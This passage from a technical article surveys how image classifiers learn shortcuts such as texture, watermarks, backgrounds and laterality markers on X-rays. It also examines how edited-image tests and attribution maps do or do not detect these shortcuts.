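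Many of the conflict images are also hard to read. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the two cues, the agreement score was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 would be perfect. They then built a new set of images that each show a clean shape or a clean texture, and scored each model by how high it ranked the right class. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the conflict images but 0.49, essentially no preference, on the new ones.

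### The case for texture

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026), who did not take part in the 2018 study, defends its conclusion but not its images. Kayyam agrees that background texture distorts the conflict test, but argues that suppression has a similar weakness because filters and shuffling never fully remove a cue. The accompanying paper, *Position*, argues that much of the evidence for shape is only evidence for local fragments. Recognising the curve of a wheel arch is different from recognising the overall form of a car, and the two camps disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest.

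Kayyam's experiment used tiny synthetic images in which squares always had a striped texture and circles a dotted one, so either cue was enough to learn the task. When the test images swapped the textures, the networks classified by texture and accuracy collapsed. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests both indicated that they relied more on texture.

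Kayyam attributes the texture preference to the convolutional design, but the evidence for this is weaker. Texture also beat shape in two networks without convolution, which suggests that the task is at least part of the cause. Training can also change the preference, since the shape share was 81% after retraining. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that convolutional networks trained on conflicting images learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Two patterns on a 28 × 28 grid are also much simpler than ImageNet images.

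Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, make a better case for texture using suppression itself. A network might lose more accuracy from shuffling than from filtering simply because shuffling destroys more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog. To allow for this, they describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements that doesn't depend on any of the tested networks. They then compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage an edit does is

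damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(clean images)

and they compare shape edits with texture edits that do about the same damage. On this scale all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the texture edit, which reverses the 2025 result.

But the matching may not have caused the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different edits. They used a warp that bends the image instead of shuffled squares, and Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter. At one typical setting, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept 72% of its accuracy under the warp and 64% under blur. Burgert and colleagues found that blur kept about 66% of the edge structure, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter, so blur removes some shape information as well as texture. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the edits, models, images and measurements they chose.

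ResNet-50 now has four different results:

| Test | Edit | Measure | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Another category's texture, by style transfer | Share of counted answers that follow the shape | 22%, so it prefers texture |
| Kim and colleagues | Clean shapes and clean textures, shown separately | Texture's share of a score based on rankings | 0.49, so it has no preference |
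| Burgert and colleagues | 36 shuffled squares, or a bilateral filter | Accuracy kept | 28% and 80%, so it needs local shape more |
| Jiang and colleagues | Warp, or Gaussian blur | Accuracy kept | 72% and 64%, so it needs texture more |

The copies of ResNet-50 aren't identical, since Burgert and colleagues trained their own, but that is unlikely to explain a spread this wide.

### What a safety claim has to name

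Suppose a safety case claims that a classifier "does not depend on texture", and the engineers take this to mean that it keeps at least 75% of its accuracy when texture is removed. ResNet-50 meets this requirement with the bilateral filter and fails it with Gaussian blur, so anyone who can choose the filter after seeing the results can decide whether the model passes. The claim has no definite meaning until it specifies the edit, its strength, the measure and the images, and the engineers should choose all of these before running the test.

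The measure also has to suit the purpose. Burgert and colleagues describe ResNet-50 as not strongly reliant on texture because it kept 80% of its accuracy, which is reasonable for judging which cue matters most. But in a pedestrian detector, losing a fifth of the correct answers after mild smoothing would be a serious failure.

Suppression also removes information, so it is more like degrading the image than changing an irrelevant attribute, and some loss of accuracy is to be expected. People lost about a quarter of their accuracy when the 36 squares were shuffled, which helps show how much loss to expect, and it would be odd to require a network to lose none. Replacing a texture while keeping the object recognisable, as a simulator can do with a stop sign, is closer to a true invariance test, so a flip rate makes sense there.

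Some researchers have begun to word their results more carefully. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a network whose answers on the conflict images moved close to people's. Citing Burgert and colleagues, it calls this a shift in preference towards shape and does not claim that the network relies less on texture.

Results from these experiments would be of limited use for a driving system, because the 16 categories in the conflict test include cars, trucks and bicycles but no people or road signs.

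## The watermark that existing tests had missed

Backgrounds and textures got their own tests because researchers already suspected them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, describe a shortcut in ImageNet itself that no existing test covered. (They are not the team that built ImageNet-E.)

Many ImageNet training photographs labelled "carton" have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle that names a carton factory or a contact there. Li and colleagues computed attribution maps, which score each part of an image by its supposed influence on the output. When ResNet-50 answered "carton", the high scores were on the characters. The usual accuracy test gave only a faint hint of this. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, the held-out images used to measure accuracy, has the watermark. ResNet-50 recognised 48% of them, compared with 76% of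 all validation images, but a classifier can do badly on one of a thousand classes for many reasons.

To find out whether the characters affected the answers, they put a transparent watermark in the centre of every validation image. It repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. It didn't have to copy the originals, because models responded to watermarks with other wording too. They called the new test set ImageNet-W and ran 19 models on it, including these:

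| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change in accuracy, all classes | Change in accuracy, cartons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on painted styles | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| SWAG, pretrained on 3.6 billion images | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| Average of all 19 | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

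The drop over all classes overstates the shortcut's effect. Averaged over the validation images, ResNet-50's probability for "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, which can account for only part of the 26.7-point drop. Much of the rest probably comes from the watermark covering part of the object or being unfamiliar. The carton column is better evidence, since covering part of a box shouldn't make it easier to recognise. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so CLIP's 12-point gain amounts to six photographs. That is weak evidence for one model, but carton accuracy rose for all 19 models.

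The second row of the table shows the training method that Geirhos and colleagues had used to raise ResNet-50's shape share to 81%. Carton accuracy rose more for this network than for any other, so a network that did well on the texture test still responded strongly to a feature that the test doesn't measure. Larger training sets reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Li and colleagues found the same kind of watermark on carton pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

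### Reducing one shortcut can increase another

ImageNet has no labels for its shortcuts, so Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a data set with two shortcuts they controlled. Each image shows a car in the centre of a scene, with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have field roads and cows in the same proportions. The two cues vary independently, so both point to the wrong class in only 0.25% of training images. The test images contain every combination equally often.

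An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% when Li and colleagues weighted the combinations as in training. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, by 11.2 when only the object was wrong, and by 69.2 when both were. That last drop is much larger than the sum of the two separate drops, 26.5 points, and it left the model right about 28% of the time on a task where random guessing would get 50%.

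They then tried training methods meant to reduce shortcuts. One of them, group DRO, gives more weight to the groups of images on which the network does worst. It needs a label for the shortcut in each image.

| Training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, backgrounds labelled | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, objects labelled | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
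| Group DRO, both labelled | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When the network is trained with labels for the background only, it nearly passes a background test but loses more than twice as much accuracy as before when the object is misleading. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble avoids this by training a separate final layer for each kind of edit and weighting the layers according to the image, but it still needs a list of the shortcuts.

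The same effect was much weaker on ImageNet. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-50 on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs, and widened the background gap from 5.2 to 5.7 points.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes the trade-off mathematically for a simple linear model. The model starts with a score for the sound evidence, then adds each shortcut's score if the shortcut agrees with the label and subtracts it if the shortcut misleads. The model is right if the total is above zero. As an invented example, suppose the sound evidence is worth 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2, and engineers then train the model to ignore the watermark.

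| Image | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, right | 2 − 3 = −1, wrong |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, right | 2 + 3 = 5, right |
| Both mislead | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, wrong | 2 − 3 = −1, wrong |

The model now misclassifies images on which the watermark had offset a misleading background. But the lowest total has risen from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that removing a shortcut always improves the worst case in this model. Group DRO on UrbanCars fits this pattern, because the loss with both cues wrong shrank in every version.

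Alavi found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of birds, where both the background and a stock-photo watermark predicted the kind of bird. Training the network to ignore the background raised its accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. So removing a known shortcut is usually worth doing, but engineers then have to rerun the tests for all other shortcuts.

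Researchers disagree about whether training against some shortcuts protects a model from the rest. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 kinds of spurious correlation from questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best of 15 models that take both images and text got 37.1% right. Because the questions came from another model's mistakes, that figure doesn't show how common such errors are. Training one of the models on synthetic examples raised its accuracy to 78.4%, and the gain apparently extended to kinds of correlation it had not seen. Alavi found no such transfer. Training a network with eight shortcuts to ignore four of them lowered its accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four misled. Alavi's network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs, on images where every shortcut was easier to use than the animal. The models in *Escaping the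 SpuriVerse* had extensive earlier training, which may explain the difference.

Engineers can also try to remove a known shortcut from a trained model. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) look for the direction in which CLIP and two similar models encode a concept, then subtract it, using data sets that include ImageNet-W. The method that separated concepts best still changed performance on images without the concept.

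### Why a pass leaves the other attributes open

Suppose a model's score is h(x) + g(u), where u is an attribute that nobody listed. If an edit doesn't change u, g(u) cancels when the tester subtracts the score before the edit from the score after it. This happens however large g(u) is, so a model that depends mostly on u can still get a perfect result on a thousand edits. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the related criticism that the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and don't check that it uses sound features. Alavi derives a guarantee on a model's error rate that holds for any type of model, but it covers only the listed edits, applied one at a time.

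Even a listed attribute can pass the test if it affects the output only in combination with another, as pavement and evening light do in the invented detector. Alavi tested this on the network with eight shortcuts, which included a corner patch, a colour tint and a border. Randomising any one of them rarely changed the label, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted label flips found none of the shortcuts in three of five training runs, while a test that measured the change in the score found all eight in every run. This is a strong reason to record scores as well as labels.

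Models that get the same results on existing tests can also differ on a new one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the arbitrary choices in training. The models' ImageNet accuracy was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was more than 20 times as large, at 2.4 points.

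A copy's performance on one kind of distortion was also only weakly correlated with its performance on another, and with 50 copies D'Amour and colleagues couldn't distinguish the correlations from zero. Heavy pixelation degrades the image, so this doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts, but it does show that training leaves much of a model's behavior undetermined. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

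They found something similar in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions that differed only in their random starting point varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test images. Two of them were equally well calibrated on the four camera types used in training but differed clearly in calibration on the fifth. A test result therefore applies only to the particular network tested, and engineers who retrain with the same data and code need to test the new model.

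### Searching for features that nobody listed

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, let an image generator propose the attributes. Their tool, Detect, uses StyleGAN, a generator with thousands of internal settings called channels, many of which control one recognisable thing, such as the height of the eyebrows. The tool works through these steps:

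1. It generates a random image, such as a face, and gets the classifier's score.
2. It calculates how sensitive the score is to each channel and keeps the most sensitive ones.
3. It shifts each of these channels separately, in the direction that should lower the score, and generates the image again.
4. It records a channel as influential if the score changes by more than 40%.
5. A model that reads both images and text sees the two images and a map of the difference, and judges whether the edit changed the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. If it did not, the channel counts as spurious.

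Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that detect glasses, a fully trained ResNet-50 with 99.7% accuracy and a SWAG model with 99.2%. They chose SWAG, which is from the same family as the last model in the watermark table, for its reputation for resisting shortcuts. About 65% of ResNet-50's influential channels were relevant to glasses, compared with only 41% of SWAG's. The spurious channels included ones for face width and lighting in SWAG, and for eyebrow height and clothing in ResNet-50.

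Detect can find an attribute that no tester thought of, but only if the generator has learned to draw it. A generator that never saw watermarked cartons has no channel for the watermark. The search also shifts one channel at a time, so it would probably miss most of Alavi's eight redundant shortcuts. When an edit changes both the glasses and something else, Chen and colleagues count the channel as relevant, which can hide a shortcut tied to the real feature. They also say that general-purpose models can't reliably judge relevance in fields such as medicine.

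In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, the tester names the attributes, such as "bangs" or "lipstick", and needs no labelled test images. CLIP translates each word into a direction in StyleGAN's settings. The program searches along that direction for the edit that changes the classifier's output most, while a penalty discourages changes to the attribute that the classifier detects. The classifier's sensitivity to a word is the average change in its predicted probability.

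To check the method against a known answer, its developers trained an age classifier on faces where nearly all the young people had bangs and nearly all the others didn't. Bangs had the highest sensitivity of the attributes tested. The search can also combine several named attributes, so it can find some joint effects that Detect would miss. But it can't find anything the tester doesn't name, and nobody would have thought to name a Chinese watermark when testing a carton classifier.

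High sensitivity to a feature doesn't always indicate a fault. A classifier of cats and dogs responded strongly to vertical pupils, which are good evidence that the animal is a cat.

Both methods found that a ResNet-50 trained to detect glasses responds to eyebrows. These findings are not fully independent, because both methods used a StyleGAN trained on the same collection of faces. If moving the eyebrows in that generator also disturbs the area around the glasses, both findings would contain the same error.

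*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) took a third approach, which starts inside the classifier. It broke down the last internal layer of a ResNet-50 into components for each ImageNet class and made a picture of what each component responds to. For each class, a person looked through the ten components whose pictures the network classified most confidently. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

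This method takes little work for what it finds, and it needs no list of features to check. It could reveal a feature like the watermark. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) tested a related method, which recovered a planted watermark that steered answers towards the class "rook". But someone still has to recognise the feature as spurious. The method also misses weak features that matter only together, because it favours components that can produce a confident answer alone.

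Finding a feature inside a network doesn't prove that the network depends on it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a classifier of aircraft types with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the classifier's internal activity into many separate features. Blurring the image regions linked to a feature lowered the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions. Suppressing the feature itself had a much smaller effect and never changed the final answer. Confirming what an inspection suggests therefore still requires editing the input.

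Replacing the human inspector with a language model can bring back the list of expected cues. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to rate features of a chest X-ray classifier from 0 (sound) to 10 (spurious), based on the five images that activate each feature most. The language model's instructions name the kinds of spurious cue to expect, such as tubes, electrodes and burned-in text.

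### When an incomplete list is good enough

No search can show that the list of shortcuts is complete, but a safety engineer can reasonably argue that it doesn't have to be. A driving system has to work only in its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions its makers intend it for. Stock-photo watermarks don't appear on a car's camera images. The remaining unidentified shortcuts don't matter if each is either that rare or too weak to change the system's answer.

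Alavi's linear model supports the part about weakness and makes it precise. Its predictions are right for every combination of misleading shortcuts exactly when the sound evidence outweighs the sum of the shortcuts it still uses. If the sound evidence is worth 2 and three unlisted shortcuts are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, no combination of them can cause an error. If each is worth 0.8, no single shortcut can cause an error, but all three together can, since 2.4 is more than 2. So the engineer needs a limit on the joint effect, which measuring many small effects one at a time won't provide. Adding up the separate effects also predicted accuracy on the combinations almost perfectly in a deep network with four shortcuts, so the simple sum is not just an artefact of the linear model. It is unknown whether the same holds for shortcuts that nobody planted.

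One way to estimate the joint effect is to change everything in the scene except the pedestrian at once and measure how far the score falls. The opposite test removes only the pedestrian, to see whether the rest of the scene can trigger a detection. Both tests need scenes from sources unconnected with the training data, because otherwise the new scenes may contain the same shortcut as the old ones.

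Evidence that misleading cues are rare has to come from the roads where the system is used, and it has to cover combinations of cues. In the UrbanCars training data, both cues were wrong in one image in 400 because they varied independently, but in a new town the backgrounds and street furniture may change together. The system's makers also need to know when conditions change, since even a new type of camera made D'Amour's eye-disease models perform differently from one another.

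The engineer could also point out that a search with Detect or an inspection of features found no other shortcuts. How convincing this evidence is depends on whether the same search finds shortcuts that engineers have planted in a copy of the model, at a strength that would matter on the road. The planted bangs tested this, but with a very strong shortcut. The search also has to examine the network that will go into the car, because a copy trained with a different random seed may rely on different features.

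## X-ray classifiers: attribution maps compared with edited images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so a network could get the right answer by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), trained networks in the same way and used attribution maps and edited X-rays to investigate what the networks had learned.

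They built two data sets. The first combined 408 positive X-rays, which others had collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from one hospital.

The network trained on the first data set did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its performance on the Spanish ones. Performance here means the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network scores a random positive X-ray higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network presumably lost half of its margin above 0.5. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on its own data and badly on the first data set, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected images from one region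 to contain fewer shortcuts.

Simpler networks had the same problem, and the labels didn't explain it either. Some patients with a positive laboratory test have no visible signs in their lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

### What the maps and the altered X-rays showed

The attribution maps sometimes gave high scores to the lungs, where a radiologist would look. But they often also gave high scores to the laterality marker, a letter that identifies the patient's left or right side, and to arrows that appeared only in the positive images collected from papers and websites. For one COVID-19 X-ray, the highest scores were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs. For another, the only highlighted region was the diaphragm.

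DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably put the altered X-rays in the new class. Together, the altered features therefore included most of what the classifiers used, but this experiment couldn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs.

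To do that, the researchers edited one image feature at a time, an approach they took from Ribeiro and colleagues' tests for language models. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images. As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The last column of the table is derived from the published p-values.

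| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved up | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

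Changing only a letter at the edge of the picture shifted the odds by a factor of a million, enough to turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into 1,000 to 1. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a marker would change the answer across a hospital's patients. The control makes it unlikely that just any pasted patch would have had the same effect, although a few random patches had a larger one.

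Testing at a new hospital would not catch every such shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either feature is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, relying on it inflates a network's score at both. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

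DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Removing the disease and keeping the marks

The marker swap changes an irrelevant attribute and leaves the disease in place. Another test is to remove only the disease, which should change the classifier's answer. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an editor for this. It combines a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays with two masks, an edit mask for the region that must change and a keep mask for the region that must not.

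Like LANCE, the program regenerates the X-ray from noise and filters out edits that don't match the text. Inside the edit mask, a text prompt guides the result. One such prompt is "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest. Outside the edit mask, the model can make small adjustments without a prompt, so that no seam appears. After each denoising step, the program restores the original content inside the keep mask.

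The keep mask matters because the editor can learn the same false association as the classifier. A pneumothorax is air around the lung that makes the lung collapse, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall. In one public data set, only 1% of the X-rays show a drain without a pneumothorax. When Pérez-García and colleagues removed the pneumothorax using text alone, as LANCE does, the editor removed the drain too. A classifier that detects drains would then correctly answer "no pneumothorax" and pass the test because of the editor's mistake.

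The researchers made 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax by protecting the drain from edits. The real test set had 16 such X-rays. For COVID-19, they removed the signs of disease from 2,774 positive X-rays and kept everything outside the edited boxes, including the laterality markers. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

| Classifier | Real test X-rays | Edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
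| COVID-19, positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, trained on the biased data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first classifier still reported COVID-19 in about 94% of the X-rays after the signs of disease were gone. Faulty edits can't explain this, because the second classifier did as well on the edited X-rays as on the real ones. Even if all its errors on the edited set came from disease that the editor had failed to remove, only a quarter of the images would be affected. It isn't clear how much of the fourth classifier's 12-point drop comes from the drains and how much from the editing. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the drop to some remaining reliance on drains.

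They also checked whether editing moves the lungs in the image. They edited X-rays of healthy lungs to add fluid and had a separate model outline the lungs before and after. On a scale where 100 is perfect overlap with the outline drawn on the original, the model scored 95.5 before editing, 93.9 after editing with masks and about 80 after editing with text alone.

Someone still has to suspect the drain and have a mask that marks it. The method also can't make some edits, such as enlarging a heart to test a model that outlines lungs, because the correct outline would change too. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that the model their filter relies on may itself be biased.

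### How a program computes an attribution map

A map needs no mask and no suspicion, because it scores every pixel of the image at once. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which says how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Take an invented COVID-19 detector with only two inputs, the cloudiness of the lungs and a laterality marker, each between 0 and 1. Its score is their sum, capped at 1:

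score = min(1, lungs + marker)

Suppose an X-ray has both features, so each input is 1. The sum is 2, far above the cap, so a tiny change in either input doesn't change the score. Both gradients are 0, and a gradient map would be blank even though the score is at its maximum.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, often an all-black image, and moving in a straight line to the real image. It adds up the gradients on the way. For input i, with image x and baseline b, the attribution is

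(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 for both inputs, and their sum is 2α at a fraction α of the way along the line. The gradient for each input is 1 until the score reaches its cap at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5, so the lungs and the marker each get an attribution of 0.5.

SHAP, a method based on game theory, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the model's score. Whichever comes first, the lungs or the marker, raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each again averages 0.5. With thousands of pixels there are too many orders to try, so programs estimate the averages.

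| | Lungs | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in the score when only this input is removed | 0 | 0 |

The edit in the last row misses the shortcut. Erasing the marker from this X-ray doesn't change the score because the lungs alone keep it at 1. The same masking hid the eight redundant shortcuts in Alavi's network. Integrated gradients and SHAP do point to the marker, and editing a healthy X-ray would confirm the shortcut, since adding the marker there raises the score from 0 to 1.

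DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Their baselines were COVID-19-negative X-rays from the training data, so a high score meant that a pixel helped distinguish its X-ray from a typical negative one.

### Maps that survive a random network

An attribution map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps each time. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

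Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same when the network's weights were random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM builds on it. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws the outlines in a picture without a trained network. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image from the last convolutional layer.

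After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so shapes in the image appear in the map whatever the gradients are. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. A person glancing at the maps from before and after randomisation could easily think that they agreed. On an X-ray, the letter of a laterality marker has sharp edges and high contrast, so it might stand out in such a map whether or not the network uses it.

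*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a variant of SHAP, produce maps that change when the model's weights are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same check to a new type of classifier that produces its own maps. The maps changed a lot, which the paper presents as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong. The check can rule a method out, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. A program that used the weights only to pick a random pattern would also pass.

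### Planted shortcuts and people who didn't know about them

An attribution map is hard to check when nobody knows which features the network uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used hand X-rays (for estimating the stage of a child's bone development), X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

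To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the planted class. They accepted a network as relying on the shortcut if this flip rate was above 85%, and as sound if the rate was below 10% for every planted feature. They judged the attribution maps against these results from edited images.

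The index used to compare the maps measures visual similarity. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The figures below are for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network, tagged X-ray, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
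| Sound network, tagged X-ray, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network against sound network, X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with a little added noise. The first row suggests that all four methods can find the tag when it is in the image. In the second row, the maps also marked the tag for a network that ignored it, so a marked tag does not prove that a network relies on it. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in both rows, probably because it highlights edges and a tag has sharp ones. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

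The X-rays in the third row have no tag, as would happen if a tester who didn't know about the shortcut picked ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem in this case. This is less clear for three of the methods, because a similarity below 0.4 means the two networks' maps did differ. But a tester normally has no sound network for comparison, and two networks can differ for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

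The researchers then tested people. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the classifier's predictions. The concept scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images. These are the median ratings:

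| Participants saw | Sound classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Shortcut classifier, not told | Shortcut classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group that rejected the shortcut classifier had TCAV scores and had been warned about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw maps rated the shortcut classifier one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they had been warned. But they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, so they didn't catch the fault. The one-point difference may mean little, since warned participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut classifier one point higher than the sound one. The study used images of dogs, so it doesn't show how well a radiologist would do with maps of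 X-rays.

### What the usual axioms rule out

DeGrave and colleagues chose expected gradients partly because of its mathematical guarantees. They wrote that methods of this family provably give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, reached a very different conclusion about the same family, in work that the journal *PNAS* published in 2024. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

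- **Completeness:** the attributions of all features add up to the model's output for the image minus its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Expected gradients does too, because its formula is the same as the general one Bilodeau and colleagues give for integrated gradients with a range of baselines.

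To see how the problem arises, suppose three hypothetical models each score an X-ray by adding a number for the lungs and a number for the brightness of the marker. The marker's brightness is 0 (black) in the baseline and 0.8 in the X-ray. The table shows what the marker adds to each model's score.

| Brightness of the marker | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
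| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 (this X-ray) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Attribution to the marker** | **0** | **0** | **0.4** |

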